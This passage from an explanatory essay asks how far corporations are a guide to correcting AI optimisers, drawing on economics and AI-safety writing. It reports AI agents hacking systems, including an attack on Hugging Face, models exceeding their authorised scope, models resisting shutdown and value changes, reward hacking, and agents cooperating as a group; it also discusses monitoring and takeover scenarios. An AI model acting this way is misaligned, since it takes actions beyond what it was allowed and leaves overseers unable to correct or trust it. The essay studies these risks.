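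There are reasons to be cautious about the finding on motive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week, although the agents' hacking had gone on for two months. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They saw no sign of it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily.

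Other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, have reported smaller incidents. The model that OpenAI held back from release, mentioned earlier, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. It may have put finishing a task ahead of its limits, or it may have misunderstood them. Clearer limits should be enough if the model misunderstood them, but may do little if training rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of its limits.

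### Changing a model and changing a firm

An operator can change what a model does much faster than a regulator can change a firm. One added instruction cut how often GPT-5 resisted shutdown from about nine times in ten to zero. Meta, by contrast, put off verifying its advertisers for years. An operator can also test an instruction many times before relying on it, which a regulator can rarely do with a new rule.

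But the same instruction can affect models differently. With wording that stopped GPT-5 from resisting, Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time, and a prompt change that redirected GPT-5.1 had no effect on Qwen3. Instructions also work only in prompts that include them. Retraining changes the model's weights, so its effects can carry over to every prompt, but developers can't easily predict how a trained habit will affect behavior in situations they didn't train for. The model that went after useless keys is a harmless example.

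A model can't refuse retraining the way a firm can contest an order, because the developer controls the weights. It can only try to influence the result through its answers. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. This is better evidence of a lasting goal than the shutdown tests with maths problems, because the models were protecting values they had acquired in training.

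Developers may also not know what to retrain. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour, according to The Decoder. It wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs, which reward a model for successful results, encouraged the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would fix the cause. In a firm, the equivalent incentive might be a bonus for each new member, which an inspector can find in an employment contract. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, so a developer may have to retrain the model and test whether the behaviour has gone.

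Finally, someone has to notice that a correction is necessary. OpenAI's agents hacked through several systems over two months before anyone realised what they were doing. Volkswagen's employees hid their emissions software for much longer, but they had to deceive regulators who were asking questions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has since said it is strengthening its monitoring and has slowed some of its research.

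## How far firms are a guide to AI optimisers

In December 2017 two science fiction writers compared corporations to the dangerous AI systems that some technologists feared. One of them, Charlie Stross, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, and likened them to the imaginary AI that maximises paperclips. Corporations openly aim to make cars or beer or to sell insurance, but Stross thinks they all share an unstated goal of bringing in revenue, because those that don't bring in revenue will go bust or be taken over by a bigger one.

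Stross concluded that regulators are the usual check on corporations and that they often fail. Some come from the industry they regulate and go easy on it. Others are too slow. For example, the European Union made websites warn people about cookies in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track them. He expected regulators to do even worse against software, which changes faster than the law.

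A firm can need revenue to survive without aiming for it, just as Alchian's travellers needed petrol without aiming for it. Stross himself said that real corporations, unlike the paperclip maximiser, have several agendas, including whatever the person currently in charge wants.

Ted Chiang's BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that such a system lacks insight, the ability to consider whether what it is doing is a good idea. He thought corporations lack it too. The people who run them presumably have insight, but markets don't reward them for using it.

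Chiang concluded that technologists feared a ruthless superintelligence because they had been ruthless themselves, and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon was a more serious problem than superintelligence.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agreed that corporations and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers, but he denied that this similarity makes fear of AI absurd. Fusion power plants would work much as stars do, he argued, but nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. He also pointed out that philosophers and AI researchers had this fear before any billionaire took it up.

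Alexander's essay also answers Chiang's point about insight. A system can understand what people want without having any reason to provide it. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Our retailer's managers may similarly know that customers hate the cancellation page but have no reason to change it.

### Whether the argument for AI catastrophe proves too much

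Grace used the comparison in 2022 to test the usual argument that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe. She replaced the AI systems in it with corporations:

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable and incoherence is wasteful.
2. Its goal is likely to be disastrous if it succeeds completely, because nobody knows how to specify what people want. A goal such as maximising revenue may be useful for a time and then do great harm.
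3. Corporations can do far more than individuals, so they will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually take control of its future.

Corporations cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity. Someone might reply that the people in them can restrain them, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace argues that the case for AI risk should then state what keeps corporations from ending humanity and show that it won't hold for AI systems. She still considers the risk a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could be nearly certain of disaster.

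The second premise looks weakest for corporations. Grace imagines superintelligent systems trying to maximise Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. In this scenario, people might buy far too much, but killing everyone would never be the best way to increase sales.

A profit-seeking firm has a reason to resist an expensive order, but regulators, courts and new owners still correct firms, though often late. Anyone who expects AI systems to escape correction altogether therefore needs to explain what those systems will have that firms lack.

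One reply is that AI systems, unlike corporations, will keep becoming more capable. A corporation employs a small share of humanity, and its staff are hard to coordinate and only partly agree about what they want. It has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else put together. AI developers, however, will always have harder problems to solve. If one political party uses AI to place its election advertisements, the other needs an AI that can beat it. According to this reply, developers will eventually build a system that could overpower humanity, even if the first systems to surpass a single person cannot.

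This gives Grace the difference she asked for, but it depends on a forecast. People may get better at controlling AI as it improves, perhaps by using some AI systems to check others. A modern soldier is much more dangerous than one with a sword, but he still can't take over a country by himself. He would need other soldiers to join him in secret, and he couldn't be sure they would keep their word. AI systems might find it easier to cooperate in this way if they were copies of one another. The reply is therefore most convincing if AI systems would readily work together against people, or if one of them could gain a large lead before anyone reacted.

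Another reply is that corporations are the wrong comparison, because governments are much more powerful. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power over their own people, with disastrous results. Unlike corporations, governments are supposed to protect their citizens and answer to them. If even they have done so much harm, corporations may have done less mainly because governments restrain them, for example by not letting them own nuclear weapons.

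Firms have always faced a state that could fine them, close them or imprison their managers, so their record shows how goal-directed systems respond to a stronger authority. It is much weaker evidence of how a system would behave if it could defeat the authority trying to correct it.

### Where firms and AI systems differ

Firms outperform individuals at work they can divide up. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence that comes from speed, from many minds working together, and from better thinking. Firms come closest to the second kind, though Bostrom reserves the term for groups far more powerful than any today. But the website suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity.

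Adding people brings diminishing returns even when a firm only has to choose the best of their ideas. Suppose that the quality of a person's ideas follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If everyone suggests one idea, the best one has an average quality of about 106 with two people, 125 with a hundred and 132 with a thousand. The firm gets this benefit only if its managers can tell which idea is best. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that a commentator took for a mistake and that a company of Go players would probably have rejected.

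The table lists seven properties that a hypothetical AI maximiser might have and that firms lack. Efficiency here means nobody can find a better way to pursue the system's goal than the one it already uses.

| Property | Why firms lack it | What it affects | Do AI systems of 2026 have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | They react no faster than their staff | Power, and resistance if the system acts before anyone can intervene | Yes, on many tasks |
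| Exact copying | They have to hire and train different people | Mainly power | Yes |
| Parts with no interests of their own | Staff have careers, consciences and families | Having one goal, and resistance | Largely, though models may have lasting tendencies from training |
| Self-improvement | They can't redesign their employees' brains | Mainly power | Partly: models help people to build better models |
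| Efficiency | Outsiders, and often their own staff, can see better strategies | Power, and how well the system resists | No: agents still make plain mistakes |
| No equal rivals | They face other firms, governments and the public | Power, and whether resistance succeeds | No: several companies have comparable models |
| No personal liability | Courts can punish their managers | Resistance | Yes: courts can punish only the people and companies behind an AI system |

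Most of these properties affect how much a system can do and have little to do with whether it has a goal. The exception is having parts with no interests of their own. A firm's staff want different things, so the firm may not pursue any single goal for long. Copies of one model working from the same instructions have much less reason to conflict. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents accepted failing their own part of the test to help the group.

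Employees' private interests can make a firm easier to correct. Suppose a retailer could avoid $50 million in fines by destroying some documents, but the clerk who shredded them could go to prison. He may refuse, or demand a bribe that leaves more evidence. An AI agent in the clerk's place cannot be imprisoned, so whether it shreds the documents depends on its training and instructions.

But employees' private interests can also make a firm resist correction. Volkswagen's employees kept hiding their software even when honesty might have served the company better. An AI system whose parts had no careers to protect would not resist for that reason, so cases like Volkswagen's are a poor guide to AI. Meta's acceptance of advertiser verification in Taiwan, where refusing would have cost it more, is a better guide. A goal-directed AI system that foresaw a correction could similarly weigh accepting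 it against resisting it.

Speed may matter even more than liability. The American tobacco companies delayed their court-ordered corrections for eleven years, but the court was still able to enforce them. An AI agent can do serious damage in an afternoon if nobody is watching to stop it.

A developer who retrains a model can replace every copy with the corrected version, while a regulator who persuades one manager still has to deal with the others. But any flaw in the model that nobody has noticed will also be in every copy.

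### What the theory of the firm offers

Economists have long studied how to get one person to act on another's behalf. In their terms, a principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager, whose interests differ and whose actions the principal can't fully observe. Jensen and Meckling's founder with the grand office is such an agent.

The ideal solution would be a complete contract, which states what the agent will receive for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why such contracts are almost never possible. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. People can't foresee every situation, and writing them all down would cost too much. Some things can't go into a contract because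 no court could verify them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI designers face the same difficulties when they specify a system's reward. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to score highly by circling the same targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes like this are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for rewards that work well even though they are incomplete.

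Some ways of giving a manager the same interests as an owner have no obvious equivalent for AI. Suppose a manager knows more than the owner about what a project will cost. If she is indifferent to risk and has enough money, the owner can sell her the project. She then keeps everything it earns, so she has a strong incentive to run it well. An AI system has no money to buy a project. Selling would also be unsuitable if the owner wanted to remain able to correct the AI, because a manager who owns a project outright doesn't have to follow the previous owner's instructions.

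The idea of renegotiation carries over better to AI. People often leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. AI designers can likewise release a system with a rough reward and improve it later, but this works only if the system accepts the changes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a robot that predicts people may rewrite its reward could withhold information from them to keep its current one. A human party to a contract may also hide information before a renegotiation, but the other party knows to expect it.

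Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also identify what seems to be a crucial difference between human agents and AI systems. A principal has to pay a human agent to put her own wants aside, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designers and so should need no such incentive. The difference shrinks once the reward departs from what the designers wanted, because the system then pursues a high reward even where this harms them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system weakly strategic, and reserve "strongly strategic" for one that might rewrite its rewards, alter its hardware or manipulate people. OpenAI's boat program was at most weakly strategic, because it acted against its designers' wishes but could not influence their decision to change the reward.

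Contracts between people also depend on law and custom to fill their gaps. A shop assistant told to put lamps on a shelf as fast as possible knows, without being told, not to push customers out of the way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that researchers try to build AI that can fill in such unstated terms the way people do. For correction, the unstated term might be that an order to finish a task lapses when someone with authority calls a halt. The models that avoided shutdown to finish their maths problems seem to have lacked this term, or given it too little weight, until the researchers wrote it into the prompt.

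Economists can also calculate what it costs to keep an agent honest. Suppose a buyer for the retailer could take a $1,000 bribe to choose a worse supplier, with a 25% chance that the firm would find out and dismiss him. If he cares only about money, he will stay honest as long as the job is worth at least $4,000 more to him than his next best option, because 0.25 × $4,000 = $1,000. Economists call this extra value an agency rent. If the chance of discovery were 1%, the rent would have to be at least $100,000.

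In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses this kind of theory to question a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano feared that AI systems which seek influence would game every standard people set for them until people lost control, and that an automated corporation might then run off with the money. Hanson objects that this forecast doesn't fit what economists have learned about agency failures.

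Economists have mostly studied agents who live under working institutions. A fraudulent fund manager has to worry about the police, and an overpaid one about rivals who would do the job for less. Evidence about such agents would offer little reassurance if AI systems could evade the police and had no honest rivals. Economists' models also rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and small changes in their assumptions can change their results a lot. Agency rent is also a narrow measure of what could go wrong, because it covers only the agent's advantage within the relationship, while Christiano worries that AI agents would use their gains to end it.

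The buyer's example shows the limits of the theory. Higher pay can deter a dishonest agent who has some chance of being caught, but the pay needed grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. An AI agent may not value pay or fear dismissal, in which case the principal would have to rely on shaping its goals.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) takes a more favourable view of principal-agent theory, and applies it both to people who delegate to language models and to models that delegate to other models. It treats scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, as a case of hidden information combined with conflicting interests. It notes that economists who design rules for people with private information already have definitions for what AI researchers now call "covert subversion", which may save researchers from reinventing old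 results. But the paper considers it likely that models acquire goals such as survival, and the shutdown experiments leave that in doubt. Better incentives won't help if a model ignores an instruction because it has misunderstood it.

### Firms staffed by AI

Firms may become a better guide to AI optimisers as AI agents take over their work. Stross noted in 2017 that corporations were rapidly automating their operations and kept people only as long as they did their jobs better than software. A retailer run entirely by AI agents could react faster than rivals run by people and make a thousand copies of its best purchasing agent. Its agents would also have no careers to protect and could not be sent to prison.

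Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions have served people partly because they depended on people to do their work. Staff can influence a firm by refusing an order, resigning or talking to a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence would fade as AI replaced human labour, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Replacing a firm's staff with AI agents could make its wrongdoing much less likely to be reported. Suppose 20 employees know that a retailer is hiding evidence from a regulator, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If AI agents replace 18 of them and never report anything, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

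The agents could also make exposure more likely. If their developer trained them to refuse to hide evidence and to report requests to do so, the retailer might be unable to hide it at all. Because the 18 agents are copies of one model, they will probably all make the same choice, whereas human employees decide partly independently. The regulator would then depend heavily on how a single developer had trained its model, and on whether the retailer could switch to a model that would hide evidence.

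One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that human staff have often been a weak check. The tobacco companies kept up their deception for decades despite employing thousands of people. An automated retailer would also still face shareholders who could vote, courts that could fine it and customers who could shop elsewhere. An inspector could even give different orders to copies of the retailer's agents in matched trials.

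These controls could weaken too. Shareholders who no longer understood what the firm was doing would probably vote as its agents advised, and an inspector might need AI to understand the agents' records, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack. If shareholders profited from an unlawful strategy, their votes would not stop it.

Replacing the agent in charge of an automated firm might correct less than replacing a human manager does. Experiments with groups of agents offer some hints of this. In Menon and colleagues' simulated investment funds, several models failed to correct what a weaker model had done before them. A new human chief executive often has a reason to expose a predecessor's mistakes, since doing so makes her own results look better. An agent that simply continues from the existing record has no such reason. Replacement might work better if the new agent starts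 with a clean record or clear instructions to look for past errors.

Neither those experiments nor the Hugging Face attack tested how an organisation of agents responds to a lawful order. Researchers could test this by ordering a simulated retailer to simplify its cancellation page, then repeating the trial with a change that took as much work but did not affect profit. They could run the retailer with copies of one model, with a mixture of models, and with a person who had to approve each reply to the regulator. If the retailer delayed only the change that reduced profit, and delayed it less when a person had to approve the replies, this would support Kulveit and colleagues' claim that human staff make firms easier to correct. If the retailer complied as readily with a mixture of models as with a human approver, having varied staff might matter more than having human staff.
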